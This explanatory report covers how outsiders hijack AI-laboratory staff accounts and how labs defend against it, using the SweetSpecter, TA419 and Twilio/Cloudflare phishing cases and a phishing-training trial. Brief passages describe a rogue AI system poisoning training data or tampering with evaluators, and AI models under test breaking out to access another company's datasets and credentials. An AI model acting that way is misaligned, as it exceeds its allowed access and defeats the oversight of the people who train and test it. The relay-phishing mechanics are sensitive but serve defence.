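# How attackers gain employees' access at AI laboratories, and how to protect training systems

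## What an AI laboratory guards and how an outsider gets an employee's access

An AI laboratory is an organisation that trains large AI models; the best known include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of what it needs to protect is digital: the finished models, the know-how for building them, and the data and code for the next one. Employees work with these every day, often from home, so each needs a login and a set of permissions. An outsider who steals a login or infects an employee's laptop can do whatever that employee is permitted to do. Protecting a laboratory therefore largely means protecting ordinary staff accounts, with methods that banks and software firms have used for years.

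### The compromised insider

A *compromised insider* is an employee whose account or device an outsider controls, usually without the employee's knowledge. Everything the outsider does appears in the laboratory's logs under the employee's name. Background checks or watchful colleagues may detect the motive of an employee who betrays the laboratory, say by copying files for a future employer. A compromised insider is honest, so there is no such motive for vetting to find. An outsider with no account has a harder start and must look for a flaw in internet-facing software or get into a building.

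The hijacked account falls between the categories that some risk guides use. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, propose that companies report on two threats from the models they run internally: models that misbehave on their own, and employees or contractors who misuse their access. They leave out external hackers, except those who collude with an insider, on the ground that stealing an internal model is probably no easier than stealing a public one. An employee with a hijacked account colludes with nobody. (The guide does ask companies whether they train staff to recognise phishing, so the case is not wholly absent.)

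In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND set out five security levels for protecting models against increasingly capable attackers. It argued that measures against disloyal insiders also reduce the risk from attackers who masquerade as insiders or get into employees' devices. This seems right for the most important controls, such as reducing the number of people who can reach a sensitive system. However, vetting helps only against disloyal employees, and phishing-proof logins help only against outsiders trying to steal credentials.

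### The systems behind the login

Laboratories differ in layout, so the table shows a typical arrangement for a company that writes software and trains models. *Model weights* are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

| System | What it holds | Who usually reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Laptops | Open sessions, working copies of code and documents | The employee, and the IT staff who manage the machine |
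| Single sign-on | The staff directory, and one login that opens most other systems | All staff log in through it; a few administrators run it |
| Chat and shared documents | Plans, results, design notes, now and then a pasted password | Almost all staff, channel by channel |
| Code repositories | Programs for training, data filtering and products, with their full history | Researchers and engineers |
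| Build systems | Machines that turn source code into finished software, and the keys for releasing it | Mostly programs; a small group of engineers sets the rules |
| Data stores | Raw and filtered training data, human ratings, test sets | Data teams, researchers and the jobs they launch |
| Training clusters | Large groups of chips that run training, and intermediate copies of models | Researchers who launch jobs; infrastructure engineers |
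| Weight storage | The weights of finished models | Ideally a handful of people, plus the programs that serve customers |

Model weights have to move between systems, and RAND counted five environments in which a model needs protection: training, research on trained models, the laboratory's own internal use, the public service for customers, and installations that another organisation runs on its own premises. Few people in any of these environments need to copy the weights file. They need to query the model or adjust it, and a laboratory can give them a narrow interface that allows only that.

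Methods are far more spread out than weights. In a later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) find them on developers' hard drives, in documentation and collaboration tools, and in the heads of researchers and executives. Many engineers and operations staff need to know a technique to apply it, and each of them adds a place it can leak from. An account with no access to the weights may therefore still give access to most of what the laboratory knows about making them.

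A newer route is through the internal AI tools that many employees now use. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with broad access to the codebase may show restricted material to a user who has no permission to see it. An intruder in that user's account would be able to see it too.

### Passwords, tokens and secrets

Passwords can fail because people choose weak ones or reuse them. According to figures that RAND cites, the 1,000 most common passwords account for 6 per cent of all passwords. In 2012 hackers got user credentials from Dropbox, the file-storage company, with an employee's password that had leaked from LinkedIn, where the employee had also used it.

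*Multi-factor authentication* adds a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone app or a small hardware key. Attackers can trick an employee into handing over a code by phone or through a fake web page, and RAND cites a $400-a-month phishing service that overcomes multi-factor authentication. With a *security key* or *passkey*, the employee has no code to give away, and the cryptographic login works only at the genuine site's address, so a fake page gets nothing it can use.

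After a successful login, the site gives the browser a *session token*, a string that the browser sends with each later request so that the user doesn't have to log in again. Anyone with a copy of the token can use the account without a password or second proof. Attackers can steal the token through relay phishing, in which a fake page passes the victim's login to the real site and keeps the resulting session. Malicious software on a laptop can also copy the token, and a security key doesn't prevent this because the employee has already logged in to the real site. With single sign-on, one stolen session may give access to chat, documents and code.

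Programs log in as well. A nightly job that copies documents from a data store to a training cluster uses a *service account*, which is an account for a program instead of a person. Nobody is there to touch a hardware key, so the job presents a *secret*, which is a password, key or token that software uses to reach another system. Engineers tend to paste secrets into places such as code and leave them there. By one count in RAND's report, 5.5 of every 1,000 code changes on GitHub, the code-hosting site, contain an unprotected secret. Toyota and Microsoft both suffered breaches after exposing credentials on GitHub.

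These weaknesses take little skill to exploit. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts to rate how feasible various attacks were for attackers of different strength. The experts judged that the weakest class, roughly one person with limited professional training, a few days and up to $1,000, could use exposed credentials and social engineering (tricking people into letting an attacker in). The ratings are rough because they are the opinions of about twenty specialists, some of whom took part only in writing, but they agree with the incident record on this point.

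### The stages of an intrusion

Security engineers often describe an attack as a chain of steps, which the defence company Lockheed Martin calls the *cyber kill chain*. For example, the target might be an engineer who maintains a laboratory's *data-filtering code*, the part of the training process that selects which documents a model learns from.

An attacker choosing whom to target can easily find names, because research papers list their authors and many people post their jobs online. The best target may be someone in operations or legal rather than a researcher. Experts told RAND that some staff in these departments hold emergency access, sometimes to every relevant encryption key, and that some of these departments have little technical background. The laboratory can see almost none of this stage because it happens outside its network. But it can limit in advance what an attacker would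 gain from any one account by applying *least privilege*, the rule that each person and program gets only the access its task needs.

**First access.** Attackers usually get in through a deceptive message, infected software or an exposed secret. *Spear phishing*, which means sending a deceptive message tailored to a particular person, is common. In a survey by the security firm Barracuda, one in five organisations had an account compromised this way in 2021. Attackers can also get in through an employee's own equipment. In the breach of LastPass, a password manager, they used a flaw in software on an employee's personal computer to record keystrokes, then used the captured password to reach sensitive company material. The laboratory's best preventive tools apply at this stage: security keys, email filtering, software that looks for malicious programs on laptops, and a ban on sensitive work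 from personal machines. It also helps if employees quickly report anything odd, since the same intruder has probably written to their colleagues.

A stolen session expires, and the owner may change the password. The intruder therefore looks for *persistence*, the ability to keep access after a password change, a restart or a partial clean-up. In 2022 an intruder got into Uber by spear phishing alone, talking their way past the authentication app. The stolen credentials gave the intruder access to the company's portal for its security software, from which they could run code on new machines and keep their access. Adding a login device, a key or remote-control software leaves a record, so a laboratory that checks every such addition has a fair chance of noticing the intruder. It then has to end all open sessions, cancel the keys and rebuild the laptop, as well as changing the password.

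**Lateral movement** is the step from the first compromised system to others inside the same organisation. At the Sands casino company, hackers broke into a poorly protected test server, found a senior systems engineer's credentials on it, and used them to compromise the rest of the network. In a laboratory, the chat history and the code repositories are natural places to look for the next credential. But the intruder also tries systems that the employee never used, and defenders can detect this through logs or a decoy, such as a file that looks valuable but that nobody has any reason to open. Firm separation between the office network and the training clusters slows the intruder's search and gives defenders more time to notice it.

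A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so copying them in bulk is conspicuous, and a laboratory can cap how fast data leaves the machines that hold them. These protections don't prevent the theft of a two-page design document. If an attacker tries to alter code, the useful checks are approval by a second person and regular comparison of the running system with a known good copy.

The chain can be shorter than this, because the engineer in the example already has permission to edit the filtering code. An intruder with that account can skip lateral movement, the stage at which strange behaviour is easiest to spot. The laboratory's protection then depends on whether it lets one person change the code without anyone else's approval.

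### Three harms

*Theft of weights* gives the thief a finished product. RAND's reasoning is mostly that training a model costs far more than running it. It quoted estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent for processing a thousand tokens (roughly 750 words) with a model once someone has it. These figures are from 2024, and the models are long out of date. The thief can also remove the safety training, and the laboratory can't monitor the copy or switch it off.

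*Theft of methods* gives the thief knowledge of how to build models, which may be worth more than a stolen model. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A stolen technique can improve every later model that the thief trains, whereas stolen weights become outdated. But the thief needs chips, data and skilled engineers to use the technique. A rival laboratory or a state already has these, while a small criminal group has none of them and would have to sell the technique.

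A training recipe is also harder to protect, because it may exist as code, as a document and in its inventor's memory, and a thief needs only one of the three. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted worried more about staff saying too much in casual conversation, at a conference or a party, than about hacked accounts. Their concern is a fair reason not to rely on login security alone. But a complicated system with tens of thousands of lines of code is easier to steal through an engineer's account than through conversation.

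*Alteration of a model through its data or code* is a different kind of harm, because nothing needs to leave the laboratory. Delaney and colleagues describe how a rogue person or AI system could poison the synthetic data that a model learns from, corrupt the training code, or tamper with the automated evaluators that score a model during training. They add that the effects could compound over time and be hard to detect. The laboratory would then use the model, and perhaps sell it, believing it was sound. An outsider in a data engineer's account has much the same opportunity as a rogue insider.

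The most detailed guidance gives this harm less attention than the other two. RAND left data poisoning out of its 2024 list of attacks because it is less likely to be part of a weight theft, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues focus mainly on keeping methods confidential. Both choices are reasonable given the studies' aims, but a laboratory that followed them closely could end up with a well-guarded weight file and much weaker checks on what went into it. The size of the weights makes stealing them conspicuous but doesn't help detect tampering, which can be a one-line change to a filter.

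Delaney and colleagues also list direct misuse, in which someone inside the company uses a powerful internal model for, say, a cyberattack. An attacker with a hijacked account could do the same. The harm in this case comes from using the model rather than from taking or changing it.

### What the public record can show

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but it noted other breaches at leading AI companies, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations.

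RAND had written in 2024 that a model at the frontier for its time had leaked irretrievably at least once and perhaps twice, citing a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. This is compatible with the finding of no thefts if a leak means that someone with legitimate access passed on a copy, and a theft means that someone without access took one. The result is the same for the laboratory, so the finding does not mean that frontier weights have always stayed under their owners' control.

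The finding is firm only up to December 2025 and less certain after that. The best-known breach since then came in July 2026 at Hugging Face, a provider of open-source AI tools, which found unauthorised access to internal datasets and company credentials, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Models Escaped and Hacked a Company in Cybersecurity Test Gone Wrong*. The intruders were AI models that OpenAI was testing, and the case involved no known theft of weights and no hijacked employee. News coverage in 2026 also appears to contain no confirmed weight theft, but that is weaker evidence than an expert review.

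Publicly known incidents are a poor sample of all incidents, because a victim must first notice an intrusion and then disclose it. RAND reports that most advanced, persistent groups, which are typically state-backed, go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Criminals who want a ransom make themselves known, and an attack that spreads to customers is hard to hide. Such attacks are more likely to come to light than the quiet copying of a research document or a careful edit to training code. Published cases therefore overrepresent attacks that are easy to notice and companies that looked for intrusions and chose to disclose them.

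The known attacks therefore don't show how often attacks happen, and a given attack may occur even if no case of it is known. Individual cases are still good evidence of how an intrusion worked and which control stopped it, and people in the field want more of them to be shared. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank priorities for the field. The leaders ranked dedicated channels for sharing incident reports and threat intelligence second in importance, behind a national strategy for deterring states from theft and sabotage.

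## Phishing aimed at AI staff and experts, 2024 and 2026

Security researchers have described two spear-phishing campaigns against people who work on AI. In May 2024, a group called SweetSpecter wrote to OpenAI employees and tried to infect their computers. In 2026, a group called TA419 wrote to AI policy specialists and tried to capture their logins. Researchers link both groups to China. No published account of either campaign reports that a victim lost control of a computer or an account, so the cases illustrate only the attackers' methods.

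### SweetSpecter, May 2024

The sender posed as a ChatGPT user who needed support and attached a compressed file. According to OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024), an employee who opened the file would have seen a document listing ChatGPT error messages while the file was installing a program called SugarGh0st in the background. SugarGh0st is a *remote access trojan*, malicious software that lets an outsider remotely control a computer, including running commands, taking screenshots and copying data.

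Posing as a customer suited the target, because a company with a popular product expects to hear from customers, and they often write from free email accounts. A message from such an account would look odd if it claimed to come from a colleague.

The email-security company Proofpoint described the same campaign soon after it happened. Its *Security Brief* reported fewer than ten targets, all of whom appeared to have a direct connection to one leading American AI organisation, which Proofpoint did not name. The organisation was almost certainly OpenAI, because the attachment has the same file name in both companies' accounts and OpenAI credits Proofpoint for its picture of the email. A "direct connection" need not mean employment, and Proofpoint also wrote of targets in universities and government service, so a few of the recipients may have worked elsewhere and had ties to OpenAI.

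Proofpoint thought the hackers were probably after non-public information about generative AI, because they targeted AI experts and the sender wanted to be put in touch with "technical personnel". The group chose its recipients carefully, but its methods were otherwise ordinary. SugarGh0st is a customised version of an older trojan that many hackers have used, and almost all the addresses the group wrote to across its campaigns appeared to be publicly available.

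OpenAI learned of the campaign from an outside source, which it calls credible but doesn't name. The source said its security team had seen SweetSpecter emailing OpenAI employees. OpenAI's security staff then contacted the people they believed the group had targeted, and found that existing controls had already kept the emails out of their corporate mailboxes.

Microsoft's *email threat landscape q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) reports that the company detected about 7.6 billion phishing emails in the second quarter of 2026. A handful of messages from an espionage group look like all the others until somebody recognises the malware and notices that the recipients have the same employer. Proofpoint could identify such messages partly because it had seen the same trojan in a few earlier campaigns, whose targets included an American telecommunications company and a South Asian government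 organisation.

SweetSpecter also wrote to employees' personal accounts, but OpenAI's specific finding that the emails were blocked concerns only corporate mail. OpenAI ends its description of the attack with a broader statement that its security mechanisms stopped the emails before they reached "employee inboxes", but it offers no evidence about personal ones. A laboratory can't filter employees' personal mail. If an employee opens the attachment from a personal account on a work laptop, the laboratory depends on the laptop's software to detect malicious programs. It may not have that protection on an employee's home computer.

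OpenAI says the attempts failed. Since it contacted the employees, it may well have asked them about their private email, but it doesn't report any answers.

The tip also led OpenAI to examine the internet infrastructure behind the campaign, where it found and banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts. The account holders had asked the model about software vulnerabilities and themes that would interest government employees, and had requested variations on a job recruitment message. OpenAI concluded that the model gave them nothing they could not have found in public sources. OpenAI was judging its own product, but the requests it lists are mostly routine.

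### TA419, February and July 2026

Proofpoint published the first public report on the group TA419 on 1 October 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy*). Since at least April 2025, Proofpoint had watched the group try to steal logins from staff at think tanks, defence contractors, universities and law firms in the United States and Japan.

The AI campaigns targeted policy experts, not laboratory staff. In February 2026 the hackers impersonated a senior Anthropic employee and wrote to an AI policy analyst at an American think tank, asking for feedback on the military use of Claude, Anthropic's model. The US military's use of Claude was being publicly debated at the time, so the request would have looked timely.

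Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) describes several more campaigns in July, in which the group impersonated prominent economists and AI figures. From 8 July the hackers posed as Lynne Parker, a former principal deputy director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and later as Heidi Crebo-Rediker, an economist and foreign policy expert. They invited people to join an AI policy committee that didn't exist, or to contribute to a supposed Senate report on export controls and supply chains.

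*Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that these first messages contained no malicious links, and that the attackers sent one only to people who replied. A mail filter that looks for bad links and attachments would find nothing in such a first message. By the time the link arrives, the recipient is expecting it and has already exchanged emails with the sender.

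The link led through a site that checked whether the visitor was human, and then to a page made to look like OneDrive, Microsoft's file-sharing service. Anyone who clicked on a document there saw what seemed to be a separate browser window asking for a Microsoft login. The hackers had drawn this window inside their own page, so it could display any address they liked. The common advice to check a site's address before typing a password therefore works only if the person looks at the real browser's address bar.

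The July campaign was about as small as the one against OpenAI. Proofpoint told Reuters that it involved fewer than ten people at a handful of organisations. Proofpoint wouldn't name them, but Reuters independently identified one as Alex Engler, a former White House official who heads a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Engler said the email that seemed to come from Parker "felt slightly, nebulously off". He checked with other people in the field and realised the sender was an impostor.

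### How relay phishing gets past a one-time code

A simple fake login page records only the password. When the thief tries it later, the real site asks for a second proof of identity, which the thief doesn't have. TA419's relay phishing gets around this because it works while the victim is still logging in.

Suppose a policy analyst types her password into the fake window. The page immediately passes it to Microsoft, which accepts it and asks for a code. The page then asks the analyst for the code. She enters it from her phone, the page passes it on, and Microsoft completes the login. Help Net Security adds that the login would also pass *conditional access* checks, which are extra rules an employer sets for logins.

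The code doesn't help because it contains no information about where the analyst typed it. It shows Microsoft that somebody with access to her phone is taking part in a login at this moment, which is true. The short life of a code protects against a thief who collects codes and tries them an hour later, but a relay needs only seconds. TA419 had even automated this step, so that its page submitted each code as soon as it was valid. (Passkeys and security keys don't have this weakness.)

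When a login succeeds, Microsoft issues a session token to the system that completed it, which in this case was the hackers' relay. Browsers keep these tokens in small files called cookies, which is why journalists wrote of stolen *session cookies*. The token is more useful to the hackers than the analyst's password or code because it opens her account without either. Her code has already been used, and her password alone would only lead to a request for another code. TA419's page also accepted, on the victim's behalf, the option to stay signed in, which makes the stolen session last longer.

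The analyst may notice nothing, since her login seemed to work normally. Her employer is more likely to notice the theft. Microsoft lists several warnings that its security products can raise after a theft of this kind, including one for a token with unusual properties and one for "impossible travel", when the same account is active in two places too far apart for anyone to have travelled between them in time. These warnings come after the hackers have gained access, and they help only if somebody acts on them quickly.

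Relay phishing occurs in mass campaigns as well as in espionage. According to Microsoft, one campaign targeted more than 35,000 users at over 13,000 organisations in 26 countries between 14 and 16 April 2026. The senders posed as internal compliance departments investigating the recipient's conduct, and led their targets to a relayed Microsoft login. Technology and software accounted for 11 per cent of the targets, behind healthcare and financial services. Microsoft mentions no focus on AI companies, but a laboratory whose staff log in with one-time codes is exposed to this kind of mass phishing as well as to groups that have studied that laboratory.

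### The two campaigns compared

| | SweetSpecter, May 2024 | TA419, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Fewer than ten people tied to OpenAI | Fewer than ten AI policy experts |
| Likely aim | Non-public information about generative AI | Knowledge of American AI policy and regulation |
| Pretext | A customer who needs support | A well-known expert who proposes a collaboration |
| First message | Carried the malicious file | Harmless; the link followed a reply |
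| What success would give | Control of a computer | An open session in a Microsoft account |
| Who noticed | A security team outside OpenAI | Proofpoint, and at least one of the targets |

Both counts come from Proofpoint and include only the emails it saw or heard about. The true numbers could be higher, particularly for SweetSpecter, because the group also emailed personal accounts.

The difference in method matters most for defence. SweetSpecter attached its malware to a single email, so a filter that caught the attachment ended the attack. TA419 waited until the target had replied, and then used a malicious web page. An organisation whose filter would have stopped the first attack could still fall for the second. However, the two cases don't establish that attackers in general have moved from malware to relayed logins. The two groups had different aims, and a thief who wants code from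 an engineer's laptop still has reason to infect it.

People outside the targeted organisation helped expose both attempts. OpenAI received a tip, and Engler asked colleagues. His check resembles Proofpoint's current advice to confirm unexpected approaches through a separate channel, such as a phone call. This works well in a small field where people know each other. Parker told Reuters that Engler was one of two people who had received suspicious messages in her name in early July. But reporters are more likely to hear from people who became suspicious, because someone who logged in on the fake page might still not know it was fake.

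Policy experts' email accounts matter to a laboratory, even though they give no access to its systems, because these experts correspond with its staff. A phishing message from an expert's hijacked account would be much harder to recognise than one from an impostor's account. There is no published report of TA419 doing this. The February email shows that TA419 had at least considered which names are respected in the field. A laboratory can do little to prevent strangers from using its employees' names in mail to other organisations.

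### How strong is the link to China?

Proofpoint calls TA419 "China-aligned", a judgement about whose interests the group serves. The term doesn't specify whether the hackers are officials, contractors or something else. The press was less careful. Reuters wrote of "Chinese hackers", and *Researchers find Chinese hacking campaigns targeting AI firms, Asian governments* (Greig, 2026) referred to government-backed groups, though it qualified this with "allegedly".

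According to Reuters, Proofpoint based the attribution on the types of malware the group used, its internet infrastructure, and its targets, which match the priorities of Chinese intelligence. The published technical details don't point to any one country. The group built its fake login window from an open-source kit and hides its servers behind Cloudflare, a service many ordinary websites use. Habits like these can help researchers link two campaigns to the same people, but they are much less useful for working out where those people live.

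The choice of targets is better evidence that the group is Chinese. Besides people who work on AI policy, the group has targeted American and Japanese specialists in defence and foreign policy, and it registered web addresses that imitated the Japan-Taiwan Exchange Association and the official site of Japan's defence minister. China has an obvious interest in all of these, but other governments would also want to read some of the same email. The argument also risks becoming circular if the targets are used to show that the group is Chinese, and its being Chinese is then used to explain the targets. Proofpoint may hold stronger evidence that it has not published.

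The accounts by Reuters, Help Net Security and Mascellino do not report how confident Proofpoint is in the link to China, and neither does ITPro's *Chinese hackers impersonate leading AI figures to harvest credentials*. Proofpoint writes that the activity "likely supports wider Chinese intelligence objectives", where "likely" describes the activity's purpose. Proofpoint's naming system gives one indirect clue to its confidence. The company assigns a number, as in TA419, only to groups it has observed enough, and it tracked SweetSpecter in 2024 under a provisional label. It therefore had more material on TA419 than on SweetSpecter, but this is mainly a reason to believe that TA419 is a single distinct group.

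Proofpoint based its attribution of SweetSpecter on traces of the Chinese language in the group's earlier campaigns, which Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the network company Cisco, had found first. Proofpoint said that it had no further evidence to strengthen the attribution and could not tie the campaigns with high confidence to a specific state objective. OpenAI called the group a "suspected China-based adversary" and cited the assessment of a credible source. That source may have been Proofpoint, in which case the two accounts rest on the same evidence and don't confirm each other.

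Proofpoint also noted that the campaign coincided with a news report of 8 May 2024 about American plans to limit Chinese access to generative AI. Proofpoint first observed the malicious attachment that same day, so the report is very unlikely to have prompted the attack, although the wider rivalry over AI may have.

The Chinese Embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment on TA419, and Reuters noted that Beijing has long denied carrying out cyberespionage. That general denial is weak evidence, because a government would issue it whether or not it was involved. A Chinese connection seems probable in both cases, with somewhat better public evidence for TA419. Direction by the Chinese state is plausible, but the public evidence doesn't establish it.

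### Other reports from 2026

Public threat reports from 2026 contain little about state-linked groups phishing the staff of AI companies. The targets described in Greig's article worked for universities, think tanks and law firms, although its headline was about AI firms. The article also covers a separate campaign that Cisco Talos investigated, in which hackers it considers Chinese state-backed used phishing emails and decoy documents against government bodies in Asia. Cisco counted 16 organisations affected or targeted in eight countries, and about 350 compromised machines. It does not describe any of the organisations as AI companies.

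The reports do contain evidence of interest in the industries and people connected to the laboratories' work. Proofpoint told ITPro that it regularly sees China-aligned groups target the semiconductor and rare-earth industries, which AI depends on for its chips. Its analyst Mark Kelly described TA419's approach to AI policy experts as an extension of the group's existing work on defence and foreign policy, and Proofpoint expects the group to keep impersonating real specialists. Mascellino mentions a related case from 2025, when a US House committee said that Chinese state-linked hackers had impersonated Congressman John Moolenaar.

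There are few reports of phishing aimed at laboratory staff, but this is weak evidence that such attacks are rare. The same is true of intrusions in general. Filters may also block the emails without anyone noticing who sent them, as happened at OpenAI in 2024 until the company received the tip.

Hackers can also seek a laboratory's technology without going through an employee. In April 2026 the White House accused mostly China-based actors of copying American models on an industrial scale, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). They allegedly used *distillation*, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. They reportedly used proxy accounts to avoid detection and manipulated the models into revealing proprietary information. This requires access as a customer, so neither mail filters nor better staff logins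 would prevent it.

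## What stops phishing: two companies attacked alike and two trials

In July 2022, attackers sent text messages to employees of two American technology companies: Twilio, which runs services for sending texts and calls, and Cloudflare, which protects websites. The messages led to fake copies of the companies' login pages, and some employees at both companies typed in their passwords. The attackers used the passwords to get into Twilio's internal systems, where they reached customer data. They tried the same at Cloudflare and failed. Neither company is an AI laboratory, but both used Okta, a common single sign-on service, and laboratories depend on logins of the same kind.

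### Why Twilio lost data and Cloudflare did not

According to Twilio's *Incident Report* (2022), the attackers sent "hundreds" of texts to current and former employees, and "some" employees entered their passwords. The report gives no exact number of people contacted or deceived. The attackers used the stolen logins to open internal administrative tools and reached the accounts of 209 customers, out of more than 270,000. They also added their own devices to the accounts of 93 people outside the company who used Authy, Twilio's app for generating login codes, which made those people's own logins less secure.

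Twilio says the texts were sent in mid-July. It discovered the intrusion on 4 August and last saw the attackers on 9 August, so they had access for at least five days and possibly more than three weeks.

According to Cloudflare (2022), at least 76 of its employees received phishing texts within one minute on 20 July, and three of them entered their passwords. Cloudflare's records show that the attackers then tried to log in with correct passwords but failed at the next step, which required a physical security key. Every Cloudflare employee has such a key and needs it for every application.

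The attackers had set up their page to relay one-time codes as well as passwords, but Cloudflare's employees had no codes to give them.

Twilio doesn't specify what second proof of identity its employees used at the time. But it says the wider campaign, which hit many other companies, collected passwords and one-time codes through fake pages, and it gave all employees security keys afterwards. The outcomes most likely differed because Twilio still accepted a second proof that a fake page could relay.

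Cloudflare also reacted quickly, but speed alone would probably not have kept the attackers out, because a relay takes only seconds. Within three minutes of the first texts, Cloudflare had confirmed that company devices could no longer reach the fake site. It suspended affected accounts as it found them, but finished resetting the three leaked passwords only after 48 minutes.

The comparison between Cloudflare and Twilio is unusually close, though not a controlled experiment, because Cloudflare found evidence on the attackers' server that they were also targeting Twilio. Cloudflare sells security products and promotes them in its report. It claims that software on its laptops would have blocked the attackers' remote-control program, but this was untested because no employee downloaded the program. The failed logins are much stronger evidence because they actually happened.

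### How a security key ties a login to the site's address

Security keys and passkeys use the same method. When an employee registers a key with a site, the device creates two matching numbers. It keeps one, the *private key*, and the site receives the other, the *public key*. The device also records the site's address alongside the private key. A later login then works like this:

1. The site sends the browser a random number, called a *challenge*, which is valid for one login.
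2. The browser hands the challenge to the security key, together with the address of the site to which it is really connected.
3. The security key looks for a private key that belongs to this address. If it finds one and the employee touches the device, it uses the private key to sign a message containing the challenge and the address.
4. The site uses its public key to check the signature, and also checks that the challenge and the address are its own.

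Suppose an employee opens a fake page whose address resembles the real one. The attackers can start a login at the real site, receive a genuine challenge and pass it to the employee's browser. But the browser is connected to the fake address, and the security key signs nothing because it has no private key for that address. The attackers' page can't request the real site's key either, because browsers let a page use only keys that belong to its own address. Even if the attackers obtained a signature for the fake address, the real site would reject it at the fourth step. They couldn't change the address in the signed message to the real one, because any change makes the signature invalid.

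The method also defeats visual tricks such as the imitation browser window that TA419 drew inside its page. The picture may fool the employee, but the security key gets the address from the real browser.

The American standards agency NIST calls this technique *name binding*, according to The CyberWire's *NIST on phishing resistance*. A draft of NIST's login guidelines, quoted by the FIDO Alliance (the industry group behind the security-key standard), defined a phishing-resistant login as one that protects secrets "without reliance on the vigilance of the subscriber". One-time codes do rely on vigilance, since they are safe only as long as the employee notices that the page is fake. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* requires phishing resistance at the highest of the agency's three levels of login security.

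### What a security key leaves exposed

A security key protects the login itself, but attackers can still steal what the login produces, take over the device used to log in, or persuade the company to accept a different login.

Once the employee has logged in, a thief who copies the session token doesn't need the security key. A company can limit the damage by making sessions expire sooner and by requiring another touch of the key before sensitive actions, such as adding a new login device. It can also tie a session to one laptop, so a copied token fails on any other machine. After the 2022 attack, Twilio ended the affected sessions and made its applications renew their tokens more often. Cloudflare runs all its logins through one service, which lets it end every session of a suspect account. Expiry is the weakest of these measures, because an intruder can copy a lot in the hours before a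 session runs out.

An infected laptop is harder to defend against because the intruder can work through the employee's own session on the employee's own machine, so tying the session to the laptop doesn't help. The main control is to let only company-managed laptops connect, and to run software on them that blocks unapproved programs and looks for malicious ones. These controls can fail, so the most damaging actions should also need approval from a second person on another machine.

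Many companies introduce passkeys but keep text-message or email codes for employees who have trouble with them. Attackers can then ignore the passkey and ask for the code. NHIMG's *Passkey origin binding shows why phishing stops at the protocol layer* warns that such fallback methods can bring back the weakness the passkey removed. Companies can prevent this by switching the codes off for staff accounts and giving each employee a second registered key, so that losing one doesn't lock them out. Companies often make exceptions for older software, but Cloudflare managed to require keys there too.

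The last gap is the help desk. A caller may claim to be an employee who has lost a phone and both keys, and ask for a new login. If the help desk agrees, the caller can register their own key, which will work on the genuine site. Help-desk staff should therefore confirm the request through a channel the caller doesn't control, such as a video call with the employee's manager or a visit to the office. They should also alert the employee through their existing contact details, and wait before restoring access to powerful accounts. Attackers who send texts may well telephone too. Twilio concluded that the same people had probably called one of its employees in June 2022 and obtained a login that way.

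### The training trial at UC San Diego Health

Companies commonly try to close the remaining gaps by training staff to recognise phishing. The usual form is *embedded training*, in which the company sends its own simulated phishing emails and shows a lesson to anyone who clicks. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues report a randomised trial of embedded training with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American medical organisation.

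The trial covered eight monthly rounds of emails in 2023. The organisation randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups of roughly 3,950 people. Employees in the control group who clicked on a link saw only an ordinary error page. In the other four groups, employees who clicked received a lesson that differed by group. It was either a page of advice or an interactive exercise, and its content was either general or about the email that had fooled them.

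On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. Using a statistical model, Ho and colleagues estimated the relative reduction at 9.5 per cent. The effect was real, but the choice of email mattered far more. Only 1.8 per cent of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, compared with 30.8 per cent for one about a change in holiday policy. The trained groups clicked on the holiday email about as often as the control group.

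The share of employees who had clicked at least once rose from about 10 per cent in the first month to 56 per cent by the eighth. Hundreds of people avoided the first seven phishing emails and clicked on the eighth. A company therefore can't identify a small careless group, train it, and assume everyone else is safe.

The result was weak partly because few people did the training. More than half of the sessions lasted less than ten seconds, and employees formally completed only 24 per cent of them. Those who completed an interactive exercise were 19 per cent less likely to click later than those who started one but didn't finish. The exercise may work when people do it, or careful people may be more likely to finish it. Ho and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, because finishing a page of plain advice brought no such benefit. But people willing to answer a series of questions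 may differ from people willing to scroll down a page, so the trial doesn't show which explanation is right.

The employees also had to take a general security course every year. Those who had taken it within the past month clicked about as often as those who had taken it more than a year before.

A click is less serious than an entered password, so the trial probably overstates how many people would have lost their accounts. Its subjects were hospital staff, and engineers at a laboratory may be better or worse at spotting fakes. The small benefit is in line with other large field trials, some of which found none. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that embedded training could make people more susceptible. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a smaller follow-up, found some improvement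 but also signs that training made employees overconfident. According to Ho and colleagues, people in the follow-up who received only an email warning of consequences did just as well as those who received training.

### Phishing written by language models

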